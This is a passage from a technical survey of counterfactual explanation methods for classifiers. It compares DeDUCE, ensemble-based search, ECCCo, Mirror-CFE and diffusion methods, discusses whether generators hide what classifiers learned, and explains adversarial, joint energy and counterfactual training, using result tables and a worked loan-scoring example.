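*DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ensemble with one network and estimates epistemic uncertainty from its features, the activations in a late layer. This works only if distances between features reflect distances between inputs. In an ordinary network, a strange image and a normal one may have almost the same features. DeDUCE therefore requires a residual network, a common type of image classifier, trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In a residual network, this also prevents different inputs from being mapped to the same features.

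Before the first explanation, DeDUCE passes the training data through the network and fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. An input whose features have a low density under these distributions is unfamiliar. With z(x′) as the features, ℓ as the classification loss and p_t as the density for the target class t, the search follows

$$g = \frac{\nabla \ell(x')}{\ell(x')} - \frac{\nabla \log p_t(z(x'))}{\lvert \log p_t(z(x')) \rvert}$$

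Dividing each gradient by the size of its own term puts the two gradients on a comparable scale. Höltgen and colleagues found that giving them equal weight worked best. As in the ensemble method, the search changes one pixel at a time, but it stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 50 per cent. The pseudocode has the same misprinted plus sign as the ensemble method's. DeDUCE is meant for debugging, where an engineer wants to know what lies just across the decision boundary, so its counterfactuals may be ambiguous.

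The fitted distributions are technically a second model, since they are used to judge whether a counterfactual looks real. But fitting them to the classifier's features takes only one pass through the data instead of a training run.

Höltgen and colleagues tested DeDUCE on 500 MNIST images, with all nine other digits as targets for each. They measured realism by searching for the most similar image that a GAN could produce and scoring the remaining difference, so lower scores are better. Real images scored 15.4 on average.

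| Method | Realism score | Pixels changed | Size of change | Failed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDUCE | 22.5 | 21 | 10.7 | 0% | 3.0 |
| JSMA attack | 23.9 | 26 | 12.6 | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| Prototypes | 23.0 | 155 | 39.0 | 0.1% | 110 |
| REVISE | 20.1 | 752 | 53.9 | 26.8% | 47 |

DeDUCE made much smaller changes than the two methods with generators, and its realism was about the same as the prototype method's. REVISE had the best realism score, but the measure is biased towards it, since images that its VAE had merely reconstructed scored 14.6, better than the real images. The prototype method's failure rate is also too low, because its outputs had an average target probability of only 0.42, with many close to 0.

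The comparison with the attack, which has no density term, is more important. DeDUCE's realism score is 1.4 points better than the attack's, only about a sixth of the gap between the attack and real images. The density term may not account for all of this gain, because the attack ran on a network without spectral normalisation. The test left out the ensemble method, which can't run on a single residual network. DeDUCE was designed for large image classifiers, but Höltgen and colleagues tested it only on MNIST.

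### Later tests of the ensemble method

Other researchers have not always found this gain in realism. Altmeyer and colleagues applied the method to ensembles on two tabular datasets, measuring implausibility by the average distance to real records of the target class. On California housing data, it scored 1.15, against 1.13 for Wachter's search and 0.58 for REVISE. On *Give Me Some Credit*, the scores were 1.21, 0.95 and 0.63. In both cases, the method's counterfactuals were no more plausible than those from Wachter's search, and REVISE's were clearly better. The method did better on MNIST, where it matched REVISE on average even with single networks. However, that average covers only valid counterfactuals, and on a poorly calibrated network the method can return what looks like an adversarial example.

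Sokol and colleagues offer a possible reason for the results on tabular data. They tested several uncertainty-based objectives with a plain ensemble, whose networks were trained on the data in different orders. The objectives gave almost identical results, so the uncertainty had little influence on the search. An ensemble evidently helps only if its networks differ enough.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, tested the method with two other sources of uncertainty, a Bayesian neural network and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout gets an ensemble from a single network by switching off random parts of it, as AVCG does. Duell and Fan compared the method with their own, PSCE, which requires a high average probability and a low variance across the networks. PSCE also trains a VAE to keep the counterfactual realistic and close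 to the original. The table gives the average IM1 over five runs of 100 test points.

| Dataset | Schut's method, Bayesian network | PSCE, Bayesian network | Schut's method, dropout | PSCE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Breast cancer | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Spambase | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-rays | 1.16 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.55 |

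PSCE had the better IM1 in nine of the ten comparisons. IM1 may favour a method that uses an autoencoder, but PSCE also had the lower score on a separate measure of implausibility in all ten. The method that did better therefore uses a generator, in this case a VAE. Duell and Fan's comparison does not separate the effect of the VAE from that of the limit on variance, so the VAE may not account for all of PSCE's advantage.

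Like AVCG's counterfactuals, those with low uncertainty are also more likely to stay valid after retraining. Duell and Fan prove that if the target class has an average probability of at least 1 − δ before an update, then afterwards it has at least

$$1 - \delta - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where D_KL measures how far the update moved the distribution over the network's weights. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual remains above 50 per cent if D_KL is at most about 0.10. In their tests the divergence was below 0.0005, but each update added only 1 per cent of the data and adjusted only the last layer, at a very low learning rate. A bank that retrains its whole classifier would probably exceed the limit.

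### The work that remains

The ensemble method needs no generator, but it makes the classifier slower to train. Ten networks take ten times as long to train as one, and adversarial training adds more. In Schut and colleagues' procedure, each training iteration uses an ordinary batch, then a second batch with the same examples and an adversarial version of each. Each network therefore processes three times as many examples as in ordinary training, and generating the adversarial versions takes further computation. Training is still quick for a small digit classifier, but for a large image classifier it could take longer than fitting a VAE.

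Explanations take more computation too. On MNIST, an average change of 38.3 in steps of 0.2 takes at least 190 steps, and each step runs all the networks. An explanation therefore takes about 9,600 network gradients with 50 networks, or 1,900 with 10. However, an ensemble has no separate generator to maintain, and retraining it also updates the measure of realism.

Schut and colleagues argue that applications that require explanations often need uncertainty estimates anyway, for instance to refer uncertain cases to a human expert. If a bank already decides loans with an ensemble, the method requires no extra fitting. If the bank uses a single network and trains an ensemble only to explain it, the ensemble is a second model, and its counterfactuals may not hold for the network. The bank would at least have to check that each one also changes the network's decision. Monte Carlo dropout avoids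 this problem if the network already has dropout layers.

All these methods also need the classifier's gradients. A random forest, which many firms use for tabular data, is an ensemble whose trees can disagree, but it has no gradient for the search to use.

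## Using the classifier's energy, and whether a generator hides what the classifier learned

A generator can make a counterfactual look realistic even when the classifier has learned little about what real inputs look like. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a plausible counterfactual from a method such as REVISE may therefore reflect the VAE more than the classifier. They propose ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), which relies on the classifier alone. They designed it to return plausible counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned what plausible inputs look like.

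### One explanation for four classifiers

In the loan example, the latent search moved the applicant from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which means more income and more savings. The score is 2a − b, so the extra savings lowered it by 1, but a reader would conclude that both changes helped. An applicant who raised only her savings would end up further from approval.

The latent search considers only applicants with equal income and savings. It therefore returns the same counterfactual for classifiers that treat savings in opposite ways:

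| Score | Effect of more savings | Latent search | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b | lowers the score | (0, 0) | (−0.6, −1.2) |
| a | none | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (a + b)/2 | raises the score | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2b − a | raises the score | (0, 0) | (−1.2, −0.6) |

The four classifiers make the same decisions for customers whose income and savings are equal, so (0, 0) is a correct counterfactual for all four, but it cannot show how the classifiers differ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a related test from earlier work, by which a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after somebody randomises the model's weights. The latent search does slightly better than that, since its answer would change if the bank raised the approval threshold.

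The objection applies more to some generators than to others, because a generator hides what the classifier has learned when it cannot produce the inputs that would reveal it. The GANs that Kumar and colleagues trained on chest X-rays could change either the black dot or the lungs, and they changed the dot when the classifier relied on it and the lungs when it did not. The decoder in the loan example, by contrast, cannot produce an applicant whose income and savings differ.

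### The distribution implied by a classifier

For each class k, a neural network computes a number μ_k(x), called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\mu_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k(x)}}$$

Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.3 per cent, and so do logits of 2 and −3. Energy-based modelling, a branch of machine learning that describes data through a function with low values where data are common, also uses the size of the logits. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy of an input for the target class y⁺ as the negative logit of that class:

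$$E_\theta(x \mid y^+) = -\mu_{y^+}(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y^+) \propto e^{-E_\theta(x \mid y^+)}$$

The second formula gives the classifier's implied distribution of target-class inputs. In the example, the energies are −5 and −2, so the first input has about 20 times the implied density of the second (e³ ≈ 20), although the classifier is equally confident about both.

Langevin dynamics draws samples from this distribution. It starts at a random input and repeats the step

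$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

where r_j is noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same few points. With very small steps and enough of them, the samples follow the implied distribution. (The published formula omits the gradient symbol, which is probably a misprint.)

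Suppose the bank's network has a logit of 2a − b for approval and 0 for refusal. The energy for approval is then b − 2a, which falls without limit as income rises and savings shrink. The samples would drift ever further in that direction, away from all real customers, because the classifier has learned the boundary between approval and refusal but not how customers' incomes and savings are distributed.

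### How ECCCo searches

ECCCo starts at the original input and follows the gradient of a loss with four terms:

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms enforce validity and proximity, as in Wachter's search. The third keeps the counterfactual's energy low, which is meant to make it faithful. The last penalises uncertainty.

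The energy term comes from the loss used to train joint energy models, classifiers that also learn to generate inputs. Their training adjusts the weights to lower the energy of real records and raise that of generated ones. In a counterfactual search, the weights are fixed and only the input changes, so the generated records contribute no gradient and can be left out of the loss. ECCCo therefore needs no Langevin sampling during the search. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried a variant that draws samples and penalises the counterfactual's distance from them. Its counterfactuals were very faithful but took much more computation and were often implausible, so they dropped the variant.

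The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted class with a set of classes that are reasonable for the input:

1. Set aside some labelled records that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each record, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the true class.
3. Find the value q that a chosen share of these scores, for example 90 per cent, do not exceed.
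4. For a new input, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An applicant with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both classes, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 gets only one. To obtain a gradient, ECCCo replaces each yes-or-no inclusion C_y with a smooth value between 0 and 1 and penalises

$$\Omega(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_y C_y(x') - \kappa\Big)$$

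With κ = 1, there is no penalty for a set with a single class.

Conformal prediction needs only one pass through the held-out records, whereas Schut and colleagues rely on a classifier that already estimates its uncertainty well. But the set of classes it produces depends only on the classifier's probabilities. If a network is 99 per cent sure that a picture of a shirt is an 8, the set would normally contain one class, so there would be no penalty. Conformal prediction guarantees how often the sets contain the true class only for new records like the held-out ones, and a counterfactual may be nothing like them.

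ECCCo trains no generator, but someone has to choose its three weights. Altmeyer and colleagues used a grid search, which for the real tabular datasets ran on 300 processors for up to an hour and a half each. The search covered all the methods they compared, so ECCCo accounts for only part of that computation.

They also found that the energy term can push the counterfactual too far. Suppose the search in the loan example gives squared distance and energy equal weight. These two terms alone balance at (0, −1.5), where the score is 1.5 and only about 1 applicant in 370 lies farther from the centre. The classification loss would push the counterfactual even further.

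### Results on house values and loans

Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to real records of the target class. For unfaithfulness, they replace the real records with Langevin samples:

$$\text{implausibility} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x', x_i), \qquad \text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} d(x', \hat{x}_j)$$

Here x_i is a real record and x̂_j is a sample from the classifier. For tables, d is the Euclidean distance. Lower values are better for both.

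The tests on *California Housing*, a dataset of house values, used one ensemble of five ordinary networks and another of five joint energy models. The averages include only valid counterfactuals.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
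| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut's method | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter's search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches a compressed version of the data.

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo was the most faithful method and by far the least plausible. REVISE was the most plausible, but its counterfactuals lay far from samples drawn from the classifier. We would expect this pattern if the objection is right. With the joint energy models, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo and somewhat more plausible. Once the classifier has learned what the data look like, its samples lie close to real records, as do the VAE's outputs. The generator therefore did not measurably reduce faithfulness when the classifier was good.

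The choice of classifier also affected unfaithfulness far more than the choice of method did. With ordinary networks, the five methods differed by at most 0.35, while switching to joint energy models lowered unfaithfulness by more than 2 for every method.

*Give Me Some Credit*, the dataset of borrowers, gave similar results. With ordinary networks, ECCCo had lower unfaithfulness than REVISE (3.84 against 4.09) but much higher implausibility (2.13 against 0.63). With joint energy models, REVISE had both lower unfaithfulness (1.01 against 1.20) and lower implausibility (0.63 against 0.78).

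Altmeyer and colleagues write that ECCCo made counterfactuals substantially more plausible than Wachter's search on both datasets, but this is true only for the joint energy models. The energy term accounts for nearly all of the gain in faithfulness. They also credit the conformal penalty with an important role, but removing it changed unfaithfulness by only 0.01 in all four comparisons.

A classifier can be accurate without having learned the data well. On an artificial dataset with two classes that a straight line can separate, an ensemble of ordinary networks was 99 per cent accurate. ECCCo's counterfactuals for this ensemble had an implausibility of 0.31, compared with 0.07 for Wachter's search. As in the loan example, the networks had learned the line but not where the data end. REVISE reached the target class for only about half of the inputs on this dataset.

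### Results on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Altmeyer and colleagues used single networks and measured the difference between images by their structure instead of by Euclidean distance.

| Method | Simple network: unfaithfulness | Simple network: implausibility | Convolutional network: unfaithfulness | Convolutional network: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
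| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Schut's method | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Wachter's search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

ECCCo had the lowest unfaithfulness for the simple network, but only by about 2 per cent, and the methods hardly differed for the convolutional network. ECCCo also had the highest implausibility for both networks. These results weakly support the claim that a generator makes explanations less faithful.

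The images suggest a different ranking. Altmeyer and colleagues judged ECCCo+'s images much better than REVISE's, which looked poor even though REVISE's VAE reconstructed real digits well. REVISE did better when they let its search take larger steps, so the settings were probably part of the problem.

When Schut's method was used to turn the 9 into a 7, the result looked like an adversarial example because the simple network had not been trained to estimate its uncertainty. When the methods were used to turn a 3 into a 5 with the convolutional network, only Schut's failed to reach the target class. Yet it had the best average implausibility for that network, so a good average does not rule out bad individual images.

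### Who can use an implausible explanation

A faithful explanation may be useless to the person it concerns. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues argue that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans. An explanation that tells an applicant to earn more and save less doesn't meet that standard, but it is valuable to the bank's engineers because it exposes a fault in the classifier. Explaining a decision to a customer and auditing the classifier may therefore need different methods.

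The bank can also detect the fault while keeping the generator by undoing the changes one at a time, as with a language model's edits to a blocked message. From the latent search's counterfactual at (0, 0), restoring the original savings raises the score from 0 to 1, so the extra savings were unnecessary and counted against the applicant. Restoring the original income lowers the score to −2. This check takes one classifier call per changed feature, but it can miss faults that appear only when several features change together.

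### What the faithfulness measure rewards

ECCCo minimises the energy, and the unfaithfulness measure uses samples that Langevin dynamics produces by moving towards low energy. The measure therefore favours ECCCo by design, much as a reconstruction error favours methods that use an autoencoder.

The sampler's settings make this worse. Altmeyer and colleagues chose the step size and the noise separately, a common shortcut for faster sampling. In theory, their step size requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they set it to 0.01. With so little noise, the sampler mostly moves downhill, so the samples gather near low points of the energy instead of spreading out according to the implied distribution. A counterfactual that is typical of that distribution but not close to a low point would score badly.

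The definition of energy is also a problem, because adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its probabilities. Suppose a second bank has a network whose logits for approval and refusal are the logarithms of the true joint densities p(x, approve) and p(x, refuse), and that these logits differ by exactly 2a − b. It gives every applicant the same probability of approval as the first bank's network. But its energy is lowest at about (0.41, 0.30), an ordinary applicant, while the first network's falls without limit. ECCCo would therefore give the same applicant different explanations at the two banks.

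This difference is irrelevant to an applicant, who is affected only by the decisions. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the network has learned what customers look like. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites another common definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. By that definition, ECCCo's use of the energy gives no reason to consider its explanations more faithful, because the part of the energy shared by all classes does not affect the decision.

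Other measures of faithfulness have similar problems. *GRAIL* (2026) explains classifiers of time series by replacing parts of a series with generated values. Its faithfulness score depends on the contrast between realistic and unrealistic replacements, and a more powerful generator can raise the score while weakening that contrast. The paper therefore also tests the generator directly, by checking how often real values fall within the ranges the generator predicts. Those ranges were least reliable for the kinds of data on which the explanations scored as most faithful.

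### Principal components as a cheap second model

ECCCo+ searches in fewer dimensions, which it finds by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, describes each input by its position along the first few, and discards the rest. PCA requires one matrix calculation and doesn't involve training a neural network. Altmeyer and colleagues gave ECCCo+ as many dimensions as REVISE's VAE.

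PCA is still a second model of the data, and it can hide the same things as a VAE. In the loan example, the direction of greatest variation is the line a = b, so PCA with one component does exactly what the autoencoder did. ECCCo+ would then also recommend raising savings.

The California results fit this. For the ordinary networks, PCA lowered ECCCo's implausibility from 1.94 to 1.20 but removed more than half of ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness over Wachter's search. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable classifiers respond to the small variations that PCA discards. With joint energy models, ECCCo+ beat ECCCo on both measures and came close to REVISE in plausibility. PCA may therefore be a good substitute for a VAE on tabular data when the classifier is sound.

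### Testing whether images reflect the classifier

Other researchers have raised the same objection for images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids generators because they make it unclear what an explanation describes. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, keep a generator but let the classifier decide where the counterfactual should be. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the space of the classifier's own features. If z contains the features of the original image and wᵀz + b = 0 describes the boundary, it moves to

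$$z_k = z - 2k\, \frac{w^\top z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach their mirror image across it, where the ratio of the two classes' probabilities is inverted. A decoder turns each point into an image, so a user can watch the change develop. In the loan example, the points at k = 0.5 and k = 1 would be (−0.6, −1.2) and (−0.2, −1.4).

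The decoder needs training with a discriminator and several other losses. The classifier's final features contained too little detail for larger images, so Chowdhury and colleagues also pass the decoder information from earlier layers. Although the classifier determines the target point, the decoder still determines much of what the user sees.

To detect adversarial changes, Chowdhury and colleagues blur each counterfactual and classify it again, assuming that blurring removes faint patterns but not real strokes. On MNIST, the share classified as the target class stayed at about 99 per cent for Mirror-CFE but fell from 100 to 79 per cent for the GAN method C3LT. However, the test can miss obvious cases. On images of blood cells, 99 per cent of the outputs of an ordinary adversarial attack passed it, as did 99 per cent of Mirror-CFE's earliest counterfactuals, although Chowdhury and colleagues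 describe the one they show as an adversarial example.

A stricter test is whether a counterfactual also flips the prediction of a copy of the classifier trained from a different random start. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to four diffusion methods, including SCE, which it introduced. Three of the classifiers were trained on data with a deliberate shortcut. The table gives the percentage of successful counterfactuals that also flipped the copy's prediction.

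| Task of the classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 98 | 91 | 78 | 93 |
| Blond hair | 80 | 64 | 52 | 98 |
| Smiles, with a copyright tag as a shortcut | 56 | 12 | 15 | 100 |
| Brightness of a square, with the background as a shortcut | 100 | 28 | 37 | 96 |
| Tumours, with the hospital as a shortcut | 29 | 45 | 60 | 100 |

ACE's 100 per cent for the squares means little, because it flipped the original classifier for only 3.4 per cent of the images. Most of DiME's counterfactuals for smiles carried over to the copy when the data had no tag, but most failed to carry over when it had one. A diffusion model can therefore keep an image realistic while the search exploits a local quirk of the classifier.

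The squares provide a more direct test because the researchers know what the classifier uses. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and the label depends on the square's brightness. In the training data, the background's brightness also nearly always matched the label, and the classifier learned to rely on the background. A faithful counterfactual should therefore usually change the background. On Bender and colleagues' scale, 100 means that the counterfactuals change the dominant feature as often as it dominates the classifier's decision. SCE scored 104, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. DiME's successful counterfactuals would have led a user to miss the classifier's reliance on the background.

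But SCE did worse without its generator, a diffusion model. It flipped the classifier's prediction for 48.5 per cent of the squares instead of all of them, and only 41 per cent of the successful counterfactuals carried over to the copy, down from 96. With the diffusion model but without the smoothed gradients, SCE flipped only 2 per cent. For these images, the generator helped reveal what the classifier had learned, provided that the search also avoided the classifier's local quirks.

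Such a test requires knowing what the classifier learned, not only how the data were constructed. *DifCluE* (2025) combines two attributes of celebrity photographs, blond hair and a fringe, into one class. It generates two counterfactuals for each face that has neither, and uses a separate network to check whether one has gained blond hair and the other a fringe. That network misses about 19 per cent of blond faces, so it would undercount successes. More importantly, a classifier might have learned only one of the attributes, in which case a faithful method would show only that one and fail the test, while a generator that added both would pass.

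Copies of the classifier can mislead as well. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* points out that a meaningless change can flip the predictions of several networks at once, as some adversarial patterns do, and so pass the copy test. SCE's counterfactuals of faces often contained masks and odd textures that probably had this effect. The paper therefore gives most weight to whether counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher who knows the right answer picks out those that changed only the shortcut, such as the background, and adds them to the training data with their original label. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors on balanced test data that disappear after retraining. It should be zero for meaningless changes, since the classifier should learn nothing useful from them.

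On the squares, SCE's counterfactuals removed 91 per cent of the errors, and those from DiDAE, which edits CLIP's image codes, removed 77 per cent. On tissue slides, DiDAE removed 35 per cent and SCE 22 per cent, but DiDAE's result varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once. Gains also depend heavily on the experimental setup, so they are comparable only within a single study. DiME removed 69 per cent of the errors on the squares in this study but only 9 per cent in the one by Bender and colleagues a year earlier.

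## Training the classifier so that its counterfactuals look real

ECCCo returned unrealistic records for ordinary networks and much more realistic ones for joint energy models, so how realistic a counterfactual looks depends on the classifier's training as well as on the search. Some researchers therefore change the training. This removes the need for a second model to learn what real inputs look like, but the classifier's owner has to retrain it, and it may become less accurate.

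### Why robust classifiers have meaningful gradients

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a nearby one that the classifier handles as badly as possible:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert z - x\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(z), y\big)\Big]$$

At each step, an attack searches for the input z within a distance ε of x that has the highest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to classify z correctly, so faint patterns gradually stop affecting the decision.

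Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, note that changing an image to raise its score for a class usually just makes it grainy if the network is ordinary, but makes it resemble that class if the network was adversarially trained. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, so the effect does not depend on adversarial training.

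Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Real images lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible images. The classifier's gradient has one part along this surface and another pointing away from it, and a penalty on the gradient's squared length is the sum of the two:

$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$$

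To tell real images apart, the classifier needs the part of its gradient that runs along the surface those images lie on. It can shrink the part that points off the surface without classifying any real image worse, so training removes that part first. The remaining gradient points towards other realistic images.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As the penalty grew, the classifiers became less sensitive to changes away from the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. Still stronger penalties reduced sensitivity along the surface too, and accuracy dropped steeply. At an intermediate penalty strength, the classifiers' gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

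The loan example has a similar structure. Suppose the bank refits its score to match 2a − b as closely as possible, with a penalty of λ times the gradient's squared length. The last column gives the share of applicants whose decision changes.

| λ | New score | Nearest boundary point | Distance from applicant | Squared Mahalanobis distance from centre | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
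| 0 | 2a − b | (−0.60, −1.20) | 0.45 | 2.65 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.23a − 0.28b | (−0.26, −1.17) | 0.76 | 4.62 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.46a + 0.19b | (0.21, −0.50) | 1.31 | 2.54 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.09a + 0.06b | (0.15, −0.21) | 1.39 | 0.65 | 18% |

With λ = 1, the score rises with savings, and the applicant learns that she should increase both income and savings. But a weak penalty makes the counterfactual less realistic, and only a strong one makes it clearly more realistic. The counterfactual also ends up about three times as far from the applicant. About one applicant in six gets a different decision, so the explanation has improved partly because the bank now uses a different rule.

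*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) found a similar increase in distance on real datasets. With more robust classifiers, counterfactual methods required larger changes and reached the target class less often. The analysis covers distance and validity but not plausibility, so the more distant counterfactuals may or may not have been more realistic.

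### Recognisable changes in images

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) showed early on that robust classifiers can produce visual counterfactuals without a generator. They wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. Their search maximises the target class's probability within a fixed distance of the original image.

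Adversarial training alone left the classifier too confident about unrelated images. Their method, RATIO, therefore adds a second term:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \epsilon_i} \ell\big(f(z), y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \epsilon_o} \ell\big(f(z), \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\big)\Big]$$

The second average is over unrelated images, for which the classifier should give all K classes the same probability, even after an attack. For small photographs, Augustin and colleagues took these images from a collection of 80 million.

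With an ordinary classifier, the search produced noise that the classifier labelled with very high confidence. With RATIO, cats gained pointed ears, deer gained antlers and vehicles gained wheels. The larger ImageNet photographs also showed features of the target class, but often looked synthetic because the features were misaligned.

The loss of accuracy depended on the dataset. RATIO lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 97.3 to 96.8 on photographs of house numbers, and from 81.5 to 74.4 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Weaker attacks during training may make the drop in accuracy smaller. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training with small perturbations keeps accuracy close to that of an ordinary network and still gives interpretable gradients, though the classifier is not very robust.

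*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) restricted the search to sparse changes, because earlier searches had also altered the background. The resulting counterfactuals revealed ImageNet classifiers that relied on spurious features. Robust classifiers tend to have meaningful gradients, and *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) showed that training a classifier to have meaningful gradients also makes it more robust.

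This approach does little for a hospital that wants to understand its existing classifier if that classifier is not robust. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* makes this objection and uses a diffusion model because, it argues, an explanation method has to work whatever the classifier's characteristics.

### Joint energy training

Joint energy training teaches a classifier directly which inputs are common. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced the approach, which maximises

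$$\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$$

The first term is ordinary classification. For the second, the network's logits μ_k also define an energy for the input as a whole:

$$E_\theta(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{\mu_k(x)}$$

Training lowers this energy for real inputs and raises it for Langevin samples. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that, after training, the same sampling tends to move almost any input towards inputs with high probability under the network.

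A plain search uses the class probabilities but not the energy, so it can miss much of what the network has learned about p(x). In the *California Housing* results, switching to joint energy models made ECCCo's counterfactuals far more plausible but improved the plausibility of those from Wachter's search only slightly. Joint energy training therefore seems to work best with a search that uses the energy.

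Training the classifier this way is also difficult, and it includes some of the work of fitting a generator. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, describes the standard procedure as unstable because the generated samples are often poor, and says it requires careful tuning and frequent restarts. *JEM++* (2021) proposes changes to make the procedure more accurate, more stable and faster.

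Adversarial training has a related effect on the energy. According to *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), adversarial examples usually have high energy, and adversarial training lowers it towards that of real images. The paper combines the two kinds of training in one objective.

### How counterfactual training works

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues also combine the two, but they replace the Langevin samples with counterfactuals. Each pass through the training data works as follows:

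1. Draw a sample of training records. For each, choose a target class at random and a real record x⁺ of that class.
2. Search for a counterfactual by gradient descent, with a limit of 30 steps by default.
3. If the target class reaches a set probability, usually 0.5, keep the result x′ as a finished counterfactual.
4. From the same search, keep the last unfinished version in which no feature has changed by ε or more. This is the adversarial example x_adv, and it keeps the original record's label.
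5. Distribute these examples among the ordinary training batches and update the weights.

With E_θ(x | y⁺) as the energy for the target class, which is minus its logit, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - E_\theta(x' \mid y^+)\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[E_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+)^2 + E_\theta(x' \mid y^+)^2\big]$$

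The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, called the contrast term, lowers the energy of the real record and raises the energy of the counterfactual. These two effects balance once counterfactuals resemble real records. The third term trains the classifier on adversarial examples, which require no separate attack because the search has already produced them. The last term keeps the energies from growing without limit.

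For a linear classifier, the gradient of the contrast term with respect to the target class's weights is x′ − x⁺, so a training step adds a multiple of x⁺ − x′ to them. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual is at (−0.6, −1.2) and the average approved applicant is at about (0.74, 0.54), so the step adds a multiple of (1.34, 1.74). This raises the weight on savings more than the weight on income, which counteracts the negative weight that caused the odd advice.

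### Features a person cannot change

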